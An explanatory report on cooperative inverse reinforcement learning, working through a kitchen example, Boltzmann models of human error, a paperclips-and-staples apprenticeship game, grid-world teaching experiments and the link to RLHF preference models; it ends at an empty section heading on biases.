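# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with an informed, imperfect human teacher

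## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person reach a goal that only the person knows. The machine has to work out the goal from what she does while also acting itself. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics study the model because people are bad at writing down what they want, and a capable machine that pursues a badly written objective can do a lot of damage.

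*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses cooking as an example. A human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or a tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. A machine helper, the learner, does not know which. On each turn, each of them prepares one unit of some ingredient or does nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish she wanted, and 0 otherwise. Malik and colleagues do not let her say which dish she wants, to imitate the trouble people have in specifying what they want, so the learner has to infer it from the ingredients she picks. If she picks tomatoes, the learner can conclude at once that she wants soup, since the sandwich contains none, but bread is weak evidence because both dishes use it.

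### What she knows, and how she falls short

The human is "informed" only in the sense that she knows the goal. The goal is represented by a parameter θ, here either "sandwich" or "soup", which determines what counts as reward. The learner starts with only a prior, which is a probability for each possible goal before it has seen her do anything. In the current form of the model, called an assistance game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), the human also knows this prior. If she knows how the learner interprets her moves, she can work out what it will believe after each one.

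Even so, her behaviour can be a bad guide to her goal in at least four ways, which need different remedies.

The teacher can make random mistakes. She might want a sandwich but pick up a tomato for no particular reason, when on another day she would have picked up the bread. Mistakes like this are the least serious kind, because a learner that knows roughly how often she makes them can outweigh them with more observations.

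The teacher can also be biased, so that her errors all lean the same way. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that treats all these errors as random will wrongly conclude that the person wants to smoke, and will grow more confident of this with each day of data.

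Evans and colleagues model one bias in detail, hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of an outcome by something like 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. Such a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow (values of 100 and 55), but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 (about 3.44 and 3.23). When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. They illustrate the bias with a diner who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. They gave their inference program three outings by one such diner, two ending with doughnuts and one at the café. The program, which allowed for temptation, put the probability that she prefers the café at 0.59, only slightly better than even, though three outings hardly justify more confidence. A program without that allowance inferred from the same outings that she prefers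 doughnuts.

A third failing is that she can teach badly even when she cooks perfectly. If she wants soup, starting with the bread is a correct step towards soup but a poor hint that she wants it. This failing should be common because, as the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out, teaching a robot optimally requires a person to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, and simply doing the task well may be easier.

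Finally, she can lack knowledge. She may look for tomatoes that ran out yesterday, so that her actions reflect both her goal and a false belief. In a similar example from Evans and colleagues, a diner takes a roundabout route to the café, perhaps to avoid the doughnuts, or perhaps because she wanted noodles and did not know that the noodle shop had closed. The human may also be unsure of her goal, for example if she has never tasted the soup. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a human who chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns what she likes by trying them, while the robot sees her choices but not how much she enjoys them. They found that a human who does better on her own does not necessarily do better with help, because the outcome also depends on how well her choices convey what she has learned. Strictly speaking, this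 human is not informed, and standard CIRL does not cover her.

### The pieces of the model

Without the learner, the problem has one cook who knows her recipe. She faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of choosing actions over time. It consists of states (how much of each ingredient is ready), actions (prepare a unit of something, or wait), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward at each step, and usually a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The value of an action, usually written Q, is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Without discounting, once one unit of bread and one of meat are ready, preparing a second unit of bread has value 1 for a cook who wants the sandwich and 0 for one who wants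 soup, because it spoils the soup recipe.

Now bring the learner back. It holds a belief, which is a probability for each goal, and it updates that belief by Bayes' rule whenever she acts:

P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

Suppose the learner initially gives each dish a probability of one half. Malik and colleagues describe a human who cooks as though she were alone. If she wants soup, she is equally likely to start with any of the three ingredients, and if she wants a sandwich, she is equally likely to start with bread or meat. The learner sees her start with bread. A sandwich-maker does this half the time and a soup-maker a third of the time, so the probability of the sandwich rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%. If she had started with tomatoes, the probability of soup would have risen to 100%.

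That small calculation is an instance of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

"Nearly so" needs a number, and the usual choice is the Boltzmann formula. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

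P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q)

The parameter β sets how rarely she errs. As Lazarski and Fisac explain, when β approaches 0 she chooses uniformly at random, and when β grows without limit she chooses only among the best actions, evenly if several tie. Between these extremes, an error that loses more value is less likely than one that loses less. The table applies the formula to her first move, leaving out the option to wait. For a sandwich-maker, bread and meat have value 1 and tomatoes have value 0; for a soup-maker, all three have value 1.

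| β | Chance that a sandwich-maker picks tomatoes | Learner's belief in soup after seeing tomatoes | Learner's belief in sandwich after seeing bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 68% | 56% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 93% | 59% |
| no errors | 0% | 100% | 60% |

Fewer slips make tomatoes into excellent evidence. They do almost nothing for bread, which tops out at 60% even if she never errs, so slips and poor teaching really are separate problems. (The doughnut-eater's bias falls outside the formula altogether.)

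When the learner has to act as well as watch, it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see part of the state, here her recipe. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected value under its belief about that hidden part. In one such plan, given by Malik and colleagues, the learner prepares meat now, then adds a second unit of bread if she responds with bread, adds more tomatoes if she responds with tomatoes, and does nothing if she responds with meat.

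This treatment makes the human part of the environment, which works as long as she ignores the learner. Once she chooses her ingredients partly for what the learner will infer from them, there are two decision-makers who must each take the other into account, and the right model is a game. It is a common-payoff game, meaning that every outcome gives both players the same reward. They have no conflict of interest, so whatever goes wrong between them must come from missing information, error, or a failure to coordinate.

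The rest of this report relies on two ideas from game theory. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Suppose the human starts with any useful ingredient at random, and the learner interprets her choice with Bayes' rule and acts on the result. The learner is playing a best response to her, but she is not playing a best response to the learner. If she wants soup, she should pick tomatoes every time, because the learner then knows at once and can start helping with the soup. But if she does that, the learner's old interpretation of bread is out of date, because she would now start with bread only if she wanted a sandwich. If the learner adjusts, so that it takes tomatoes to mean soup and bread to mean a sandwich, both dishes come out right every time.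 Neither player can then gain by changing strategy, so the pair is an equilibrium.

Another arrangement also produces the right dish every time. In the solution that Malik and colleagues computed, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the learner can take it to mean that she doesn't want soup.

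The optimal policy pair, which is the pair of strategies with the highest expected shared reward, is always an equilibrium. If either player could raise that reward by changing strategy alone, the pair would not be optimal. But not every equilibrium is optimal, so two players can settle into one that is worse than another.

### Where the problem came from

The problem first arose in control theory. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Kalman posed the problem of recovering the objective behind a control rule in 1964 and solved it for systems with a single input. In artificial intelligence, according to an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, partly because people and animals have no reward function that an observer can look up, and partly because a machine might learn a task better by first learning the demonstrator's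 goal. In their survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) stress that IRL removes the need to write the reward function by hand.

In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* became the first paper to treat the problem in terms of Markov decision processes. The main difficulty they met was that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits every behaviour, since nothing is then better than anything else. They proposed heuristics for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring a reward function under which the observed behaviour is better than the alternatives by a wide margin.

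The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a machine can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, without identifying that function. The helper in the kitchen can tolerate less ambiguity because it is not trying to copy the cook. It has to prepare the ingredients she has not prepared yet, so it needs to know which dish she is making.

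A separate line of work studied how to help a person rather than copy them. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described an assistant that observes a user and treats her goal as the hidden part of a POMDP. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) called this kind of problem a hidden-goal Markov decision process. They proved that finding the assistant's best actions is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

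*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of the idea and tests it in a simulated kitchen with eight recipes and twelve computer science students. The assistant began with a Boltzmann model of the user and updated its belief over recipes by Bayes' rule. It chose actions as if it would know the recipe for certain after one step, so it never acted just to gain information. With the better of two versions of the assistant, the students needed 1,175 actions for tasks that would have taken 3,188 if played optimally without help. This is good evidence that inferring goals can save work, but weaker evidence about people with messier aims, because the students were following set recipes in a game where it is easy to act close to optimally. The paper also assumes that the user is "oblivious" to the assistant, meaning that she cooks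 as she would alone.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that assumption and made the human a player in the game. The human and the learner share the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. They had two objections to using plain IRL to get machines to do what people want. The first is that a machine that watches someone in the morning can infer that she wants coffee, and if it then adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the machine the fixed objective of getting her what she wants and letting it learn what that is.

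The other, more fundamental objection is that IRL assumes the human does the task efficiently, and efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee in front of a passive machine never shows it where the spare coffee is, or what to do when the pot has been on the hotplate too long. The machine would learn more if she explained the steps and pointed things out, and if it asked about the buttons and tried making coffee itself, even if its first attempts were bad. IRL doesn't allow for this, because the machine only observes and assumes that everything she does is the most efficient way to make coffee.

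The human's actions both help cook the meal and inform the learner, and she can make mistakes at both. The problem is what each side should do, and what happens if the learner is wrong about how she chooses her actions. A learner that has settled on the convention "tomatoes mean soup, bread means sandwich" does very well with a human who follows it. With a human who wants soup and starts with any useful ingredient, it will be certain of the wrong dish one time in three.

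## A shared-reward game in which only the human knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several players, so the next state and the reward depend on what all of them do. The table shows each element of the game and its value in the kitchen example, where the human wants either a sandwich or a soup.

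| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states of the world, which both players see | how many units of bread, meat and tomatoes are ready |
| A^H, A^R | the actions open to the human and to the learner | for each of them: prepare a unit of one ingredient, or wait |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | whatever either of them prepares joins the pile, with certainty |
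| Θ | the possible values of the goal parameter θ, of which only the human sees the true one | sandwich, soup |
| R | the reward, given the state, both actions and θ | 1 for the dish she wants, 0 otherwise |
| P₀ | the starting distribution over states and goals, which both players know | an empty counter, and a probability of one half for each dish |
| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | 1, if a late dish is as good as an early one |

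The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a goal θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. In each round, both players look at the current state and choose their actions. They then receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), and each sees what the other did. The next state follows from T. The goal stays the same throughout.

A policy can use everything a player has seen so far. The human's policy turns the history of states and actions, together with θ, into an action, while the learner's policy has only the history to go on. That history leaves out the rewards. The learner earns a reward in every round but can't look at it, since otherwise one finished sandwich could give the goal away. The value of a pair of policies is the expected total

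E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, a^Hₜ, a^Rₜ; θ) ],

where the sum runs over rounds t, and the expectation averages over the goals in P₀ as well as any chance in the transitions. An optimal policy pair makes this as large as possible.

Neither player is rewarded for teaching or learning in itself. The human teaches only if a better-informed learner will produce enough extra reward to make teaching worthwhile. In research on optimal teaching, by contrast, efficient learning is the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare their game with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer looks for incentives that will make an employee maximise the employer's profit. Unlike the employee, the learner in a CIRL game has no desires of its own.

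The game's definition doesn't include human error either. In an optimal policy pair, the human always picks the right action. To study a human who makes mistakes, one has to fix her policy in advance, for instance with the Boltzmann formula, and then find the learner's best response to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe many existing IRL methods this way, each as a best response to a fixed assumption that the human is either flawless or noisy.

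A NIPS reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it strange that both players should know the distribution over goals, P₀, since the human presumably just has her own goal. The reviewer suggested reading P₀ as the learner's prior belief, which is sensible for the learner's half of the game. But the human has to anticipate the learner's conclusions, so the model still requires her to know that prior. This might be realistic for a factory-built machine with a published prior, but it is an idealisation for most other machines.

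### One planner in place of two

Games in which players share a reward but have different information are very hard to solve in general. The general model of such games is the decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which each player receives private observations and has to act on those alone. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more players is complete for NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No algorithm can therefore solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, where the exponent grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An ordinary POMDP, which has one agent, can be solved in exponential time.

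Their proof illustrates where the difficulty comes from by translating a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to cover an n-by-n grid with tiles of given types so that neighbouring tiles match. In the game, chance picks two positions on the grid, and each player sees one of them and names a tile to go there. The players lose a point if the two tiles couldn't both belong to a correct tiling, for example because the positions are next to each other and the tiles clash. Neither player knows which position the other saw, so they can be certain of never losing a point only if they agree beforehand on a complete and correct tiling. A position takes only a few binary digits to write down, so that tiling can be exponentially larger than the description of the game.

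Players in this situation have to form beliefs about each other's beliefs, and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the doubly exponential complexity to that requirement. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains the same difficulty as the lack of a belief that all players share. If a communication channel makes every observation public, the problem reduces to a single-agent problem.

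In a CIRL game, the human may have no way to make her observation public. A common belief still exists because she has seen everything the learner has seen, so she can compute the learner's belief exactly, and the learner knows she has it right. The only private information is θ, which the human alone knows and which never changes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exploit this with a method from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all the players share. The coordinator gives each player a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to every piece of private information the player might hold. In their smallest example, two controllers each see a shared bit and a private bit, then choose one of two actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of the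 four combinations of bits, so each controller has 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare. Once the coordinator has seen the shared bit, each prescription only has to cover the two values of a private bit. That leaves 16 pairs of prescriptions to compare for each value of the shared bit, or 32 in total.

In the CIRL version, the coordinator sees the state and the human's actions but never sees θ. The learner has no private information, so its prescription is an action. The human's prescription is a decision rule δ that assigns an action to each goal, such as "tomatoes for soup, bread for a sandwich". The coordinator learns about θ from the action the human takes when she applies the rule. This is an ordinary single-agent POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so it has |S|·|Θ| hidden states. If there can be zero, one or two units of each of three ingredients, the kitchen has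 27 world states and, with two goals, 54 hidden states.

The theorem that justifies the swap has a short proof. Given any pair of policies for the human and the learner, the coordinator can insert the history so far into the human's policy, which leaves a decision rule that depends only on θ. It can also run the learner's policy on the same history to get an action. The coordinator can therefore reproduce whatever the pair does. Conversely, both players have seen everything the coordinator has seen, so each can work out what the coordinator would choose. The human then applies the rule to her goal, and the learner takes the action chosen for it.

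For this last step, the learner has to know the human's decision rule, which is part of the coordinator's choice, but not her goal. It can know that she picks tomatoes for soup and bread for a sandwich without knowing which of the two she wants, and it has to know this to interpret her choice of tomatoes. Another of the NIPS reviewers thought the step was wrong or at least unclear, because it seemed contradictory that the learner could simulate a choice that includes the human's decision rule.

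In any POMDP, an agent that knows its current belief about the hidden state can act optimally without remembering the rest of the past. The coordinator and the learner see the same things, so they hold the same belief. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the learner's policy depends only on the current state and its belief, and the human's depends only on those and θ. This makes the learner's belief a sufficient statistic. In the cooking example, the human can choose what to do from the goal, what is on the counter, and how probable the learner thinks soup is, without remembering the earlier steps.

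When the human follows a decision rule δ, the learner's Bayesian update reduces to ruling out every goal for which δ prescribes a different action from the one she took, then rescaling the probabilities of the remaining goals.

In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state has to include everything each player has privately observed. With two possible observations per round, one player has more than a million possible histories after twenty rounds. In the kitchen there are still only two possible goals after twenty rounds, so the reduction saves an exponential amount of computation.

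The drawback of the reduction is that the coordinator has many actions to choose from. It can pair any of |A^H| to the power |Θ| decision rules with any of the learner's |A^R| actions. That makes 64 combinations in the kitchen, and over four million if the cook chooses among ten dishes instead of two. POMDPs are also already hard to solve. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* presents the reduction as a useful theoretical tool and a basis for practical methods, since exact solutions are hard to obtain. Malik and colleagues later found a way to avoid enumerating the decision rules.

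A bigger limitation for anyone who wants to build such a machine is that the coordinator doesn't exist. Two real players can carry out its plan only if both know it in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal policy pair as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. The belief update above also depends on this coordination, because it uses δ. Suppose the learner expects tomatoes for soup and bread for a sandwich, but the human follows a different, equally good plan and waits because she wants a sandwich. Under the learner's rule she would never wait, so every goal gets probability zero and the update can't rescale the probabilities to sum to one. Engineers can program the machine to follow its half of the plan, but they can't ensure that the customer follows hers. A game may also have several optimal plans, so even two players who understand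 the theory might choose different ones.

### Paperclips and staples

A game small enough to solve by hand shows what an optimal pair looks like and how it differs from IRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this type of game an apprenticeship game. It has a learning phase, in which the human acts while the learner watches or takes turns with her, and a deployment phase, in which the learner acts alone.

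Each phase of this game consists of a single action. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The learner starts with a uniform prior over θ. The human goes first and can make two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. The learner can then make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The shared reward is the total worth of everything they make.

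By the time the learner acts, it has all the information it will ever get, so it should maximise expected reward under its current belief about θ. Because the reward is linear in θ, the learner can do this by acting as though θ were equal to m, its mean under that belief. Ninety staples are then worth 90(1 − m), fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 90m. The learner should therefore make ninety staples if m is below 4/9, ninety paperclips if m is above 5/9, and fifty of each if m is in between.

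Now suppose the human gives an expert demonstration: she maximises the reward from her own two items and ignores what the learner will infer. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above 0.5. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, where all three choices tie.

A learner that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each. This is IRL followed by sensible planning, and it is the learner's best response to an expert demonstrator.

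The human's best response to that learner is a different matter, because her choice now determines the learner's batch as well as her own.

| She makes | The learner makes | Total worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Staples are her best choice when 92(1 − θ) is greater than 51, which means θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Paperclips are her best choice when 92θ is greater than 51, which means θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these two values, she should make one of each.

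When θ = 0.49, if the expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, the learner adds 90 more, worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the learner makes 50 of each and the total rises by 4.08 to 51.

This example proves the theorem, which requires only one apprenticeship game in which the human's best response to a learner that expects expert demonstrations is to give some other kind. IRL can therefore undermine its own main assumption, because in such a game a human who understands how the learner works has a reason to stop behaving as the learner expects.

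In this game, the learner does no worse by wrongly assuming expert demonstrations. Once the human adopts the new thresholds, two staples mean that θ is below 41/92. Its mean drops from 0.25 to about 0.22, so the learner should still make 90 staples. One of each means that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, with a mean of 0.5, so the learner should still make 50 of each. The learner's old responses remain the best ones, and the pair is in equilibrium. A learner that still assumed expert demonstrations would conclude from one of each that θ is exactly 0.5. That conclusion would almost always be wrong, but the learner would still make 50 of each, which is the best response.

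The next table shows how much the teaching helps on average. Its figures come from integrating the totals over θ, not from the paper.

| Arrangement | Expected total |
|---|---|
| The learner ignores her and makes 50 of each | 51.50 |
| Expert demonstration, and the learner's best response to it | 69.00 |
| Equilibrium with teaching | about 69.27 |
| The learner knows θ | about 69.28 |

Watching an expert adds 17.5 to the expected reward the learner could achieve by ignoring her. Deliberate teaching is optimal here, but it adds only another 25/92, or about 0.27. Little more could be gained, since a learner that knew θ outright would do better than a taught one by less than 0.01. Teaching adds so little because the expert's demonstration already leads the learner to the right batch unless θ is close to 0.5. Only about 11% of the time does θ fall between the two thresholds, and teaching then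 gains 2.5 on average and never more than 5.

Mistakes matter more in this game than a lack of teaching skill. If θ = 0.2 and the human makes one of each item by accident, her own items lose only 0.6 in worth (from 1.6 to 1), but the learner makes the mixed batch and the total falls from 73.6 to 51. The learner produces far more than she does, so it magnifies the effects of her mistakes as well as her intended signals. If she slipped like this in 1.5% of the cases that call for two of one item, the expected loss would cancel the average gain from teaching.

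The result in this example depends on the human and the learner having different abilities. One of the NIPS reviewers noticed this and asked whether the result would hold if their abilities were the same. In this game it would not. If the learner could also make only two items, the three totals would be 4(1 − θ), 2 and 4θ, and the mixed choice would never be strictly better than both of the others. The result would also fail if the human had the learner's machinery. She would then make 50 of each whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, even if she were not trying to teach, and the learner could copy her.

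Teaching can help even when the human and the learner have equal abilities. In the kitchen they have identical actions, and it still helps if she starts a soup with tomatoes. Teaching is useful when the learner's best action depends on something about the goal that her own best action doesn't reveal. The different production limits are one way to create this situation.

### Demonstrations on a grid

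For games too large to solve by hand, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated the human's best response and tested the approximation in simulations where programs played both the human and the learner.

The task was to move a robot around a grid. Rewards depended on a few landmarks, whose influences, called "features", were strongest at their centres and faded with distance. The reward at a location was the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight, and the goal parameter θ was the list of weights. Each weight could be anything from −1 to 1, so a landmark could raise or lower the reward. Both players knew where the landmarks were, but only the human knew the weights. In the first half of the game, she steered the robot from the middle of the map while the learner watched. In the second half, the learner took control and tried to collect as much reward as possible. According to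 Hadfield-Menell's later account, it started from a random point, so it needed to know more than the way to one good spot.

The learner used maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the probability of a demonstrator taking a path grows exponentially with the path's reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner uses a path's feature counts, the totals of each feature along the path. Two policies with the same expected feature counts earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are, so a learner that reproduces the right counts will do well even if it has the weights wrong.

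This suggests a way to teach. The simulated teacher first computed φ_θ, the feature counts that the learner would expect to see if it knew the true θ. She then chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) stands for the feature counts of that path. The first term is the reward that the path earns. The second is a penalty for showing the learner counts that differ from the ones it would associate with the true goal. The number η sets how much reward she will sacrifice in order to be informative, and the researchers tuned it before the game by cross-validation. With η = 0 the rule gives an expert demonstration. A better penalty would measure how much reward the learner ends up losing, but that takes much longer to compute, and they used squared distance as a substitute.

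In the illustrated example, the map has two areas of high reward. The expert goes directly to the better one and stays there, so the learner infers little beyond where the highest reward is. The teaching program visits both areas, which gives the learner a much more accurate estimate of the rewards.

The experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on maps with three features and maps with ten. For each condition, the researchers drew 500 random sets of weights and gave the same sets to the expert and the teacher. Their main measure was regret, the reward the learner loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. They also measured the distance between the estimated and true weights, and the difference in the behaviour the two sets predict (the KL divergence). Lower values are better on all three measures.

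| | Expert, 3 features | Teaching, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Teaching, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in predicted behaviour | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Squared error in the weights | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching cut regret by 98% with three features and by 73% with ten, far more than in the paperclips game. All the differences between expert and teacher were statistically significant (F > 962, p < .0001), so chance in the draw of weights is very unlikely to explain them.

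With ten features, regret was almost three quarters lower after a teaching demonstration than after an expert one, even though the estimated weights were nearly as wrong. One path can't convey ten weights accurately, but it can apparently convey what the learner needs to know about them to get around the map.

The 2016 paper says that the gap between expert and teacher is especially large with ten features. But the gap in regret is only slightly larger with ten features than with three (11.8 against 11.1), and the gaps on the other two measures are much smaller. Hadfield-Menell's later interpretation, that three weights are easier to teach than ten, is better.

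The conditions favoured the teacher, though. She knew which inference method the learner used, knew her own weights exactly, and never took a wrong step. She also had only one path in which to convey everything. One reviewer, assuming the expert was also limited to one path, wondered whether this limit alone could explain the result. It might explain much of it. An expert who started from several places would probably end up at different landmarks, and the learner could infer the map from perfectly efficient demonstrations. The experiment didn't include that comparison.

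Another reviewer complained that there was no test on real data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations optimised for fast learning. This is a prediction from the incentives in the model. An experiment with two programs on a grid can't show whether people notice those incentives, or whether they can work out a good teaching path without a computer.

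The researchers also varied β, the parameter in the Boltzmann formula that sets how competent the learner expects the human to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate β, between random moves (β = 0) and perfect play.

The low end is easy to explain, since a learner that takes every move for an accident can't learn anything from the teacher. The high end is more surprising, because this teacher made no accidental moves, but many different sets of weights have the same best path. Suppose the first of two landmarks is worth 1 and the second is worth either 0.9 or 0.1. In both cases a perfect demonstrator might go to the first landmark and stay there, so a learner that expects perfection couldn't tell the two cases apart. A learner that allows for some noise considers a detour past the second landmark possible in both cases but much more likely if that landmark is worth 0.9, so the teacher can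 take the detour to communicate the higher value.

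## Modelling the teacher's errors

The learner's error model is its estimate of how likely the human is to take each action under each goal, including by mistake. The usual error model is the Boltzmann formula, and a single choice in the kitchen example shows how much the learner's conclusions about the goal depend on an accurate β.

### What one action is worth

Take the moment when one unit of bread and one of meat are ready. More bread is then worth 1 to a sandwich-maker and 0 to a soup-maker, and tomatoes are worth the reverse. If those are her only options, a Boltzmann-rational human picks the right ingredient with probability

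e^β / (e^β + 1),

which comes to 0.73 if β = 1 and 0.95 if β = 3. Because the goals mirror each other, a learner that starts from even odds ends up with the same number as its belief. If she picks tomatoes, the probability of soup rises from 0.5 to 0.73 when β = 1, and to 0.95 when β = 3.

Suppose she wants the same dish every day and the learner sees her make this choice each time. Each day she chooses tomatoes adds β to the log odds that she wants soup, and each day she chooses bread subtracts β. With β = 1, she has to choose tomatoes on three more days than bread before the learner is 95% sure she wants soup. With β = 3, one more day is enough.

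Now suppose β is really 1 but the learner assumes 3. The teacher picks the wrong ingredient 27% of the time, and a single ingredient is enough to make the learner 95% sure of a dish. If it starts cooking once it is 95% sure, it will start after one day and make the wrong dish 27% of the time. With the right β and the same rule, it would watch for about six days on average and be wrong about 5% of the time, which matches its confidence. Assuming 1 when the truth is 3 does less harm here. The learner takes a little over three days to reach the confidence it could have had after one, but it almost never makes the wrong dish.

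### The case for the Boltzmann formula, and its faults

One way to justify the formula is to assume that the human misjudges the value of every option by a random amount each time she chooses, and takes the one that looks best. If the misjudgements are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side), her choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, and a larger β corresponds to smaller misjudgements. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this derivation for people who compare answers from a language model.

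Another justification derives the formula from conditions that a sensible model of choice might satisfy. According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), two such conditions are enough to determine the formula when applied to both choices and values in a Markov decision process. One is monotonicity, which means roughly that improving an option should not make her less likely to choose it. The other is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that how often she picks bread relative to tomatoes does not depend on what else is in the cupboard.

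That independence condition also causes the formula's best-known fault. *LESS is More* (2020) illustrates it with a person who can reach a goal by going left or right, both equally good. The formula gives each a probability of 0.5. If the right side instead has three slightly different paths, the formula gives each of the four paths 0.25, so the predicted chance of going left halves even though the choice is essentially the same. Luce proposed the axiom behind the formula for discrete, clearly different options, but the paths open to a moving body form a continuum in which many are nearly identical.

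The same thing can happen in the kitchen if the learner counts three identical tins of tomatoes as separate actions. With β = 1, it then expects a sandwich-maker to spoil her sandwich 52% of the time instead of 27%. Bread now raises its belief in the sandwich to 81%, and tomatoes raise its belief in soup to 63%, instead of 73% in each case. *LESS is More* addresses this by letting the similarity between options affect their probabilities, so that near copies don't each count as a separate option. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* also advises against using the formula when actions are correlated.

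Another fault of the formula is that it treats the errors at each step as independent, whereas people often repeat the same mistake. Suppose there is a 27% chance that the human has mixed up two unlabelled jars and so reaches for the wrong ingredient every day. Seeing her choose tomatoes on ten days then gives the learner no more information than seeing it once, and the learner should stay 73% sure that she wants them. A learner that uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 will instead be 99.995% sure.

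*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) deals with this by assigning probabilities to whole policies instead of separate actions. Policies with a higher expected return start out more probable, and the learner updates the distribution as it watches the teacher. Seeing a wrong jar on Monday then raises the learner's estimate of the chance of a wrong jar on Tuesday. The distribution is hard to compute because the set of all policies is an enormous continuous space that programs can only approximate.

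The people who train language models rely on the Boltzmann formula as well, usually under another name. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators look at two answers and mark the better one, and developers fit a reward function r to their marks. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(w preferred to l) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(w) − r(l)))).

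This is the Boltzmann formula with two options, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) writes it that way, with β as the annotator's rationality. As in the kitchen choice above, when two answers differ in reward by 1, an annotator with β = 1 prefers the better one with probability 0.73. With only two options, near copies of one can't take probability from the other. But if annotators share a bias toward confident-sounding answers, hiring more of them still won't cancel it out.

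### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

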